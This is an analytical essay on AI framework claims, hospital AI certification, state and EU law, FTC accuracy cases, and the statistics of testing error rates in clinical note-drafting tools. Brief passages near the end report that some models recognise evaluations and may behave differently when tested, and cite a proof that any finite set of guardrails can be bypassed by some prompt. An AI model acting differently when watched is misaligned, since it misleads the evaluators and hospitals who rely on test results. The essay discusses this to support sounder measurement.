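A good result in one laboratory might not carry over to a hospital, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping. Vigeant and colleagues cite analyses indicating that FDA-cleared AI can perform significantly worse outside the settings where its makers developed it.

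CHAI had partly addressed this point before the editorial appeared. In the October announcement, its chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of independent assurance together with "local monitoring and validation", so the laboratories were never meant to be the only test. That reply covers local differences, but not who would pay for the network or how the laboratories would get enough patient data to represent the country.

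As of late 2026, CHAI appears not to have brought the network of certified laboratories into operation, so a hospital that wants an independent test has to arrange one itself. Orr-Ewing's slides are dated January 2025 but describe events of that June in the past tense, so they probably come from early 2026. Under the heading "Certify", they list resources for testing and validation, access to real-world data, and governance platforms, but no laboratory network. The products labelled "certified" in the slides are governance platforms, software that helps a hospital inventory its AI tools, monitor them and in some cases validate them locally.

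### The hospital makes a claim

Hospitals also make claims about AI to patients, insurers and regulators, and can now cite a certificate from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced that it would work with CHAI on playbooks, tools and a certification programme, and said the partnership would bring AI guidance to more than 80 per cent of US health care organisations.

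The two bodies published their guidance that September. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes it as non-binding and lists its topics, which include governance, privacy, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment. CHAI followed it with a set of playbooks in June 2026. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), the playbooks cover topics including oversight committees, impact assessments and vendor supervision, and give hospitals a practical way to earn the certificate.

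The Joint Commission launched the voluntary certification, called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, about a week after the playbooks. It is open to US hospitals and health systems. The programme does not validate or certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A hospital can therefore be certified while using a poor tool, much as a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can sell one.

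It is unclear whether the Joint Commission's certification requires a hospital to test its AI tools on its own patients. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) lists five areas of standards, including "monitoring, evaluating, and validating safety, performance, and responsible use". The natural way to satisfy this is to run each tool on local records and compare its output with the patients' outcomes. But a hospital might also try to satisfy it by reviewing the vendor's validation study and setting up a channel for complaints. The law firm's summary fits either approach, so the certificate alone is no evidence that the hospital has tested a particular tool.

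In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026) announced the first certificate for a health system. In fairly careful wording, Hackensack Meridian writes that the certificate signals it has safeguards, monitoring processes, education and accountability structures "in place to support" safe and effective use. Like Workday's two awards, the certificate is based on an outside assessment of the organisation, not of any one tool.

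### How the CHAI guidance scored

Vigeant and colleagues compared CHAI's guidance with the Trustworthy AI guideline issued by South Korea's science ministry. Seven evaluators, four in the United States and three in South Korea, scored both sets of documents from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive) on seven dimensions. They worked independently at first, then discussed their differences until they agreed on a single score.

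| Dimension | CHAI | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Core principles | 4 | 5 |
| Coverage of the AI lifecycle | 4 | 5 |
| Instrument design and tools | 4 | 3 |
| Governance context | 3 | 5 |
| Breadth of stakeholders | 4 | 4 |
| Operational maturity | 2 | 4 |
| Public accessibility | 5 | 3 |

CHAI scored higher on practical tools, largely because of its model card, and on public access. The Korean guideline scored higher on governance because it is backed by government authority and legislation. The widest gaps were two points, including one on operational maturity, which is whether organisations use the guidance routinely. The evaluators gave CHAI a 2 because the guide was still a draft and few US health systems had adopted it. They do not list the 2026 playbooks among their materials, so that score may be out of date.

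The evaluators agreed reasonably well before their discussions. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64 for CHAI and 0.47 for the Korean guideline. Some of the final scores don't reflect disagreement among the evaluators. On the Korean guideline's core principles, for example, two evaluators gave a 3 and five gave a 5, and the group settled on 5.

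The study compared documents and did not evaluate real-world effectiveness or clinical safety. The rubric's original five dimensions come from concepts that appeared in more than half of a set of other frameworks, including the AI RMF, so a high score on them mostly means that a document covers what similar documents cover. Operational maturity and public accessibility were added after a pilot. The scores don't show whether a hospital that follows the Korean guideline has safer AI than one that follows CHAI's.

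### The federal disclosure rule

While CHAI was drafting its voluntary card, federal rules already required some vendors to disclose much of the same information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. Yet more than 96 per cent of US hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, added requirements for predictive tools within that software, such as sepsis alerts.

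From January 2025, vendors of certified software had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these attributes, which included who built and paid for the tool, its training data, its known risks, how its developer validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to apply risk management to their predictive tools. ONC set no minimum level of performance, so a weak tool could comply if its vendor disclosed the weakness. CHAI built its card to fit these requirements, and the card's instructions cite the relevant paragraph of the regulations beside many of the fields.

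In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the requirements, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The proposal would have cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule, HTI-5, released on 26 October 2026, cut only 14. ONC still removed the model-card requirements in full, both the source attributes and the risk-management duties, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The main provisions take effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by Congress's audit office.

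ONC's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. It added that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the question opposed the removal, and that some said the cards' real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Those commenters seem right, because a committee deciding whether to buy a tool has time to read about its training data, while a doctor on a night shift doesn't. Figures on how often clinicians open the cards can't show whether the committee used them. FDA oversight can't fully replace the cards, because many of these tools fall outside the agency's review of medical devices.

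Disclosure before purchase would not have been enough anyway, as Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation shows. In prior authorisation, an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. According to these records, the AI in Texas approved 62 per cent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The records don't prove that the clinicians were right each time, but neither a model card nor a hospital's certificate would have revealed how the system behaved in use.

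HTI-5 also gives vendors less reason to fill in CHAI's card. The registry's page still presents the card as a way to help meet HTI-1, but after 28 December vendors will no longer need it for that purpose. They may keep completing cards if enough hospitals refuse to buy without one.

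## What the law does with a framework claim

Although the federal disclosure rule for health software is ending, other laws still affect what a company can gain or lose by citing a framework. Colorado and Texas both wrote a legal defence for companies that follow one. In the European Union, a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to have met certain legal duties. US consumer protection law punishes deceptive advertising, and a vendor that advertises an accuracy figure faces more risk than one that advertises alignment with NIST.

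### Colorado's defence

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially contribute to decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Companies had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required a deployer to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework, among other factors. If the deployer did this and met its other duties, such as yearly impact assessments, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

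The act also contained an affirmative defence, which a company could use even after it had broken the law. The company had the burden of proving that it "discovers and cures a violation" as a result of adversarial testing, an internal review or feedback it had encouraged from users. It also had to prove that it was "otherwise in compliance with" both the latest version of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Instead of those two, it could use another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated.

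This defence depended partly on how the system behaved. A company could hardly prove that it had cured a discriminatory hiring tool without comparing the tool's results before and after the fix. The framework condition concerned process and would have been hard to prove or disprove. A certificate would have helped with ISO/IEC 42001, but there is no official one for the AI RMF. A company could have produced an attestation like the one Workday got from Coalfire, but the attorney general could have replied that NIST didn't write the criteria. The act let the attorney general make rules about the defence, and those might have settled the matter.

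No company got to use it, because legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

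The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mentions neither NIST nor ISO and has no framework defence. It also drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Complying with the act is not a defence under any other law.

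A vendor's marketing can still matter in Colorado because, if someone sues over discrimination under state law, the vendor is liable only to the extent that its customer used the product in a way the vendor intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. A brochure could therefore be evidence of what the vendor sold the tool to do. The act also excludes tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review, and most of it does not apply to health-care providers covered by federal privacy law. Software that drafts a doctor's notes would probably fall outside the act for both reasons.

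### What Texas offers

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a court from finding a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation in one of four ways.

| How the defendant discovers the violation | Does it also need to follow a framework? |
|---|---|
| Feedback from a developer, deployer or someone else | No |
| Testing, including adversarial testing | No |
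| Following guidelines set by state agencies | No |
| An internal review process | Yes |

An internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The AI RMF itself would presumably qualify.

Law firms read this clause differently. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance with a framework as a safe harbour on its own. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition that applies to violations a company finds by reviewing its own risks. The second reading fits the text better because the clause ends with the words "an internal review process". Those words make sense only as a way of discovering a violation, and they would serve no purpose if following a framework were enough.

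On that reading, a company would have to prove that its own review found the violation and that it substantially complied with a framework. A company that found the violation by testing its product would not have to prove compliance with a framework. Unlike Colorado's defence, this part of the Texas law does not require the company to fix the problem. A separate provision gives the company 60 days' notice before the attorney general can sue, and bars the suit if the company fixes the violation, documents the fix and changes its policies where necessary.

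Few companies are likely to need the defence, because the harms the Texas act bans are mostly intentional ones. A developer or deployer breaks the discrimination rule only if it intends to discriminate unlawfully, and under the act "a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. If a hiring tool rejected older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones without anyone intending it, its vendor would not have violated this law.

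The state did get new powers to investigate, as Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*. After a consumer complains through an official website, the attorney general can demand any metrics the company uses to evaluate the system's performance. This part of the law is the most likely to make companies disclose behavioural evidence, but only if they have measured their systems.

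The Colorado and Texas defences would not help Workday against Derek Mobley, whose claims arise under federal and California law. Colorado's defence applied only to actions by the attorney general, and the Texas defence covers only actions under the Texas act.

### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act gives standards a more formal role. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for recruitment and credit scoring, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers them. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

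ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet this definition, because ISO and its partner body wrote it as an international standard and not in response to a Commission request under the Act. It also covers an organisation's management rather than its products. Even if the Commission accepted it for the Act's duties on quality management, a certificate would not show whether a particular product was accurate enough. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality-management standard for the Act, prEN 18286. A buyer whose supplier claims the presumption can ask which harmonised standard the supplier followed and where its reference appears in the Official Journal.

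The presumption concerns process for some requirements, such as running a risk management system, and behaviour for others, such as achieving an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act sets no number for accuracy, but the provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure it. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. This resembles the self-declarations that US vendors make about the AI RMF, except that an authority can check the assessment against legal requirements and penalise the provider if the system falls short. An authority can also require changes to a system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk.

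Providers don't have to meet these requirements yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

### Advertised accuracy and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. It can act against a company for making a performance claim that is false, or for making one without adequate evidence. Its cases are therefore the most direct legal test of a vendor's claims about a product's behaviour.

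Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a human or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company advertised accuracy of over 98 per cent across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. In testing, the model correctly classified about 53 per cent of non-academic AI-generated text. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that comparison is fair also depends on how often the tool flagged human writing, but the 53 per cent result seriously undermines the advertised claim either way.

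Workado settled without formally admitting wrongdoing. It can no longer make claims about how well its detection products work without "competent and reliable evidence", which it must keep and describe on its website. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), what counts as adequate evidence for AI is still unsettled, but it will probably have to include information about how the company tested and trained the model.

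Two cases from late 2024 involved broader claims. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias and among the most accurate on the market. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for these claims and had trained the software on far fewer people's faces than it said. Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and said they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons in schools and set off alarms for items like laptops and water bottles. Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts. Describing what their products would do was enough to expose both companies to FTC action, even without an advertised percentage.

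The FTC has since become less willing to restrict AI companies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review its existing orders and change or drop those that unduly burdened AI innovation, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports. That December, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *No More Rytr's Block* counts more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and warns that few precedents are safe.

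FTC orders over performance claims seem less likely than most to be dropped. The complaint against Rytr was about what customers might do with its tool, and when the FTC dropped that order, it objected to condemning a technology because somebody could misuse it. Workado's case was about what the company told its customers. The FTC gave the Workado order final approval in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan, and appears not to have changed it since. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service.

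The FTC might even use deception law against companies that follow state AI laws. In a proposed policy statement in the summer of 2026, it warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A vendor that adjusted its hiring scores to comply with a state law might then have to be careful about how it described those scores.

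### Why vendors might prefer the vaguer claim

An investigator can check a claim of 98 per cent accuracy by running the product on a suitable sample of text. If the result is 53 per cent, the company has to explain the difference. If the company has no test of its own, it may lose the case without argument about the exact figure.

The claim "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is much harder to prove false, because NIST lets organisations choose which parts of the framework to use. The FTC would have to find a vendor that had done almost nothing, or persuade a court that customers took the phrase as a promise about performance. The second argument might work against a brochure that said "aligned with NIST, so you can rely on every result", but a careful vendor would leave out the claim about results.

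Some claims about frameworks are easy to check, such as whether a vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The FTC has taken action against many companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a former scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. When a vendor claims only to be "aligned" with a framework, the vagueness of that word protects it more than the reference to a framework does.

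A vendor's lawyer might therefore advise it to delete the accuracy figure and keep the sentence about NIST. Workado's settlement shows how this could happen. In a letter to customers that the FTC drafted for it, quoted by CyberScoop, the company says it has stopped making the disputed claims and won't make new ones "unless we can prove them". Workado could comply by running better tests or, more cheaply, by never mentioning accuracy again. State officials can add to this pressure, as Texas did in its 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies over advertised error rates.

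The law should still prohibit false numbers. If Workado could advertise 98 per cent accuracy without evidence, a rival that truthfully reported 85 per cent would look worse, and buyers would learn to ignore both figures. But deception law covers only the claims companies choose to make. Making a silent vendor disclose a number requires a different rule, such as the EU's duty to declare accuracy, New York City's bias audit requirement for hiring tools, or purchasing rules like the federal government's.

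The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the same department as NIST, took a broader view. Its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) says that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. It also says that independent certification could help for some systems, but that requiring it for all would be impractical and that compulsory licensing might favour companies already in the market.

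### Should the law reward good process?

The best argument for a defence like Colorado's is that a careful company can have bad luck. Suppose one vendor's product makes a serious error once in 10,000 uses on average, and a careless rival's does so three times as often. If customers use each product 5,000 times a year, the careful vendor has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one serious error in a year, and the careless one has about a 22 per cent chance of none. A court that looked only at whether harm had occurred would often punish the wrong company. It would do better to look at how each one had tested and monitored its product.

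This argument gets weaker as the number of uses grows. With 500,000 uses each, the vendors would expect about 50 and 150 errors, and chance would almost never hide the difference. For products used as widely as Workday's, there is less need to infer the tools' behaviour from the company's procedures, provided somebody collects the outcomes.

A company also has a reason not to look for faults if it is liable for every one it discovers. Colorado and Texas both dealt with this by protecting companies that find their own violations, which seems sensible.

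The usual objection is that such defences reward paperwork. In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon describes compliance under the original act as "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks" and welcomes the clearer rules that replaced it. The objection is strong against the framework condition, because both invoice-checker vendors in the earlier example could have met it with the same paperwork. It is weaker against the requirement to discover and cure a violation, which a company can't meet with policies alone.

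Colorado's new rules don't solve the problem either, because a company can send every notice on time and offer human review while using a tool that nobody has tested for discrimination. Dropping the old defence removed some paperwork, but it also removed the reward for finding and fixing faults. Legislators could have kept that reward and replaced the framework condition with a requirement to produce test results from before and after the fix. Texas comes closest because it protects companies when testing uncovers a violation, but it sets no standard for the test.

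## How behaviour is measured and what a number supports

A legal duty to test an AI system would still leave open how to run the test and what the result shows. One vendor might find 1 error in 500 easy cases, and another might find 6 in 3,000 ordinary ones. Both could report an error rate of 0.2 per cent, but the second test is much better evidence.

Suppose a hospital tries out a tool that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes, which doctors then edit and sign. The hospital's reviewers check 3,000 drafts and find a severe error in 6 of them, or 0.2 per cent. The example is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any real test of the same size.

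### From a property to an interval

The hospital must first name the property it wants to measure. "Accuracy" is too vague, because a draft can record every word correctly and still leave out the one symptom that mattered. The hospital must also choose whether to review the drafts or the signed notes, which show how the tool and the doctors perform together. The hospital in the example reviews the drafts, which show how the tool behaves.

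It then needs a definition of failure that two reviewers would apply the same way. Here a severe error is a statement or omission that could seriously harm the patient if a doctor signed the draft unchanged, such as a tenfold mistake in a dose or a missing allergy. The definition can change the rate as much as the choice of tool. If the hospital counted only errors that had harmed someone, it might find none in the same 3,000 drafts. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to settle the relevant risks, the amount of testing and the thresholds for each system. It is best to settle these before anyone sees the results, since evaluators may later be tempted to pick a threshold that the tool has passed.

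The cases should come from the setting where doctors will use the tool, for example through a random draw from every clinic and shift. Cases from ten enthusiastic volunteers probably wouldn't be representative, because the volunteers may speak more clearly into the microphone than their colleagues.

The hospital should test the version it intends to use, with the same settings. The product combines a language model with speech recognition, a template and the vendor's instructions to the model, so testing the model alone would miss a transcription error that turns "fifteen" into "fifty". Even the full product may produce different drafts from the same recording, because AI systems can behave differently when given the same input, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report. Running some of the recordings several times would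 show how much the drafts vary.

Next, reviewers compare each draft with the recording, and somebody has to check the reviewers. NIST's pilot of its ARIA programme shows why. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes seven applications submitted by five organisations. The applications were meant to plan meals, plan trips or answer questions about television series without giving away the plot. Annotators labelled 508 dialogues and judged, among other things, whether the application had broken its rules about what to tell users. In the uncalibrated judgments that NIST (2025) reports, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide in another 111 cases. The calibrated set has 49 yeses and 218 noes. Yeses therefore make up 29 per cent of the definite answers in the uncalibrated set and 18 per cent in the calibrated one.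 The sets differ in size, so calibration may not account for the whole gap, but a buyer who saw only one of these percentages would not know how much it depended on the graders.

The hospital could check its reviewers by planting known errors in some drafts. If the reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, the real drafts probably contained 7 or 8 errors rather than the 6 they found. False alarms can also distort the count when errors are rare. A reviewer who wrongly flags one sound draft in 1,000 would add about 3 false errors, so a second person should reread every draft that the first one flags.

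The last step is to report an interval. The hospital wants to know about next year's drafts, and another 3,000 would probably not contain exactly 6 severe errors. For 6 in 3,000, the standard exact method gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.07 to 0.44 per cent. If the true rate were 0.44 per cent, the hospital would expect about 13 errors and have a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing 6 or fewer. At 0.07 per cent, it would expect about 2 and have the same chance of seeing 6 or more. The test supports a claim of fewer than 1 severe error in 200 drafts, a limit the hospital could write into a contract. It neither supports nor rules out a rate below 1 in 1,000.

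This calculation treats the draft notes as independent, but errors often cluster because the tool repeatedly mistranscribes the same speaker. Suppose 20 doctors supplied 150 notes each, and errors in notes by the same doctor had a correlation of just 0.01. The 3,000 notes would then carry about as much information as 1,200 independent ones (3,000 divided by 1 + 149 × 0.01), and the interval would be more than 50% wider.

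NIST's AI 800-3, a February 2026 report on benchmark statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's score on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is the score it would get across the wider pool of similar questions. A buyer nearly always wants generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because the test might happen to contain easy questions. NIST analysed 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It found that the method estimates generalized accuracy correctly and often gives more precise measures of uncertainty than current techniques.

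### When reviewers find no errors

Of the 3,000 drafts, 300 come from consultations held through an interpreter, and none of these contains a severe error. The tool may still make severe errors in such consultations, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise "zero severe errors in interpreted consultations".

If each draft has a probability *p* of containing a severe error, the probability of *n* drafts in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

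(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 300 drafts the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. That is more than twice the upper end of the interval for the full sample, so the clean subgroup provides the weaker guarantee. The rule puts the whole 5 per cent on one side; a two-sided interval like the earlier one would have an upper end of about 1.2 per cent. If the tool made severe errors in interpreted consultations at the overall rate of 0.2 per cent, there would still be about a 55 per cent chance of seeing no severe errors in 300 drafts. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance would be about 22 per cent.

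The same arithmetic shows how much review a vendor needs before it can advertise a very low rate.

| Claimed maximum rate | Outputs to review if none has a severe error | If reviewers catch only 80 per cent of severe errors and find none | If perfect reviewers find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | about 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | about 4,750 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 375,000 | about 475,000 |

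### Pieces Technologies and 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries and other documentation for hospitals. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is a false or misleading output from a generative AI system. The two limits are equal. Four major Texas hospitals gave Pieces their patients' data to produce summaries, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

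Texas attorney general Ken Paxton alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. Healthcare Dive reported that the company denies wrongdoing and believes its error rate is accurate. The agreement requires Pieces to describe its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*.

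By the rule of three, someone would have to review about 300,000 outputs without finding a severe error to support the advertised rate. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries, so it had enough to review. At three minutes each, reviewing 300,000 of them would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Software could reduce this work by selecting suspicious summaries for clinicians to read, but Pieces would then need to measure how many severe errors the software missed, which also takes a large sample.

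The advertised rate could still be true, since a company could make a product that good and be unable to prove it. But a hospital that sees such a figure should ask how many outputs people reviewed and what they counted as severe. If they had reviewed 10,000 outputs and found no severe errors, the evidence would support a rate below about 1 in 3,300. That limit is still better than the invented tool's result, but it is about 30 times the advertised rate.

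### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. It does not widen if the hospital has measured the wrong thing or if the vendor changes the product the following week.

Vendors who rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models, can easily measure the wrong thing. The vendor of a note-drafting tool might cite its underlying model's score on medical exam questions. A high score suggests that the model knows a lot of medicine, but the tool could still leave an allergy out of a note. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) complain that organisations often judge AI by static benchmarks, internal demonstrations or short tests, which reveal little about real-world performance. Truong and Koyejo observe in *AI Measurement Science* that new benchmarks appear faster than researchers can establish how well they measure anything. *Toward an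 evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on lessons from aerospace and drug development to argue that metrics must apply to real-world performance and that evaluators must keep refining them.

A public benchmark's questions may also have appeared in a model's training data. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a testing programme that keeps its data secret for this reason and publishes measures of uncertainty with the scores. The programme began with three tests and results for one model, so few buyers will find results for their product yet. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests.

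Even a hospital that tested the right thing has a problem when the software is updated. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. If the vendor of the note-drafting tool switches to a new language model, the hospital can't assume that the old error rate of 0.2 per cent still holds. It can repeat the test, but a sample of 3,000 might be too small to show whether the rate has changed. Suppose the new version makes 12 severe errors where the old one made 6. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 24 per cent of the time, so the hospital couldn't tell a doubled error rate from chance.

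People also use a product differently than testers do. In the ARIA pilot, NIST tested applications with fixed prompts, with "red teamers" who tried to make the applications break their rules, and with people doing realistic tasks. It scored each kind of test from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning greater risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
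| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but the scores within each row also differ by type of test. The television guide looked riskiest when people used it for realistic tasks, and the meal planner looked riskiest on the fixed prompts. A buyer who saw only the fixed-prompt results could have underestimated the television guide's risk and overestimated the meal planner's. The scores are rough, since the fixed-prompt test for the television guide had only three prompts and NIST was still working out how to quantify the scores' uncertainty.

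A newer problem is that some models recognise tests. Rao and colleagues mention cases of this, which raise the suspicion that those models behave differently in ordinary use. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) adds that models can also detect the purpose of an evaluation, and connects this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people start optimising for it. If a model makes fewer errors when it recognises a test, its measured error rate will be too low, and a larger sample of the same test would make the hospital more confident in that rate without correcting it.

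The best protection is to draw cases from routine use. The hospital's 3,000 drafts came from real consultations, so little marked them as a test. This is harder for rare emergencies, which a hospital may have to simulate, and for agents that could do serious damage while they are being observed.

### NIST's guidance on measurement

Since releasing the AI RMF, NIST has published a good deal on how to measure AI systems. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft about running automated benchmarks. NIST sought comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and appears not to have issued a final version. In July 2025 it outlined a possible international standard on TEVV, the testing and evaluation activities that the AI RMF calls for, but did not expect that draft to prescribe particular methods.

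AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, covers monitoring after a system goes into use. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers and divides monitoring into six categories. For the hospital, functionality monitoring would mean checking whether the rate of severe errors stays near 0.2 per cent, and human factors monitoring could mean checking whether doctors still read the drafts before signing. Compliance, the category closest to a framework claim, is only one of the six. The report mainly lists unsolved problems, so a vendor can't conform to it, but a buyer could use it to decide what to ask. Practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring and were often unsure what to monitor, and one workshop participant said that recording uncertainty was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

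The document most likely to turn up in brochures is AI 200-2, a draft that NIST released on 7 August 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages, which the hospital might carry out like this:

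| Stage | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Decide that it wants to save doctors time without adding severe errors to patients' records |
| Define and construct | Define a severe error, choose how to sample drafts and plan the review |
| Apply and measure | Run the tool and have reviewers grade the drafts |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Calculate the interval, then ask what the test missed, such as other hospitals |

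The draft would give a buyer more than the AI RMF does, because nobody can complete the third stage without data. But like the AI RMF, it has no list of tests that every system must pass, so a vendor with poor results could still say it had followed the framework. Marks, a risk consultant, fears that organisations will turn the method into another checklist, even though NIST discusses Goodhart's law in the draft. He suggests asking vendors what they were trying to learn, why they chose their measurements, what limited the results and what they didn't test. The comment period closed on 6 October, and NIST appears not to have finalised the draft since.

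### The June 2026 proof

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, and said it supported a move from one-time security fixes to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. He concludes that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that will get past it.

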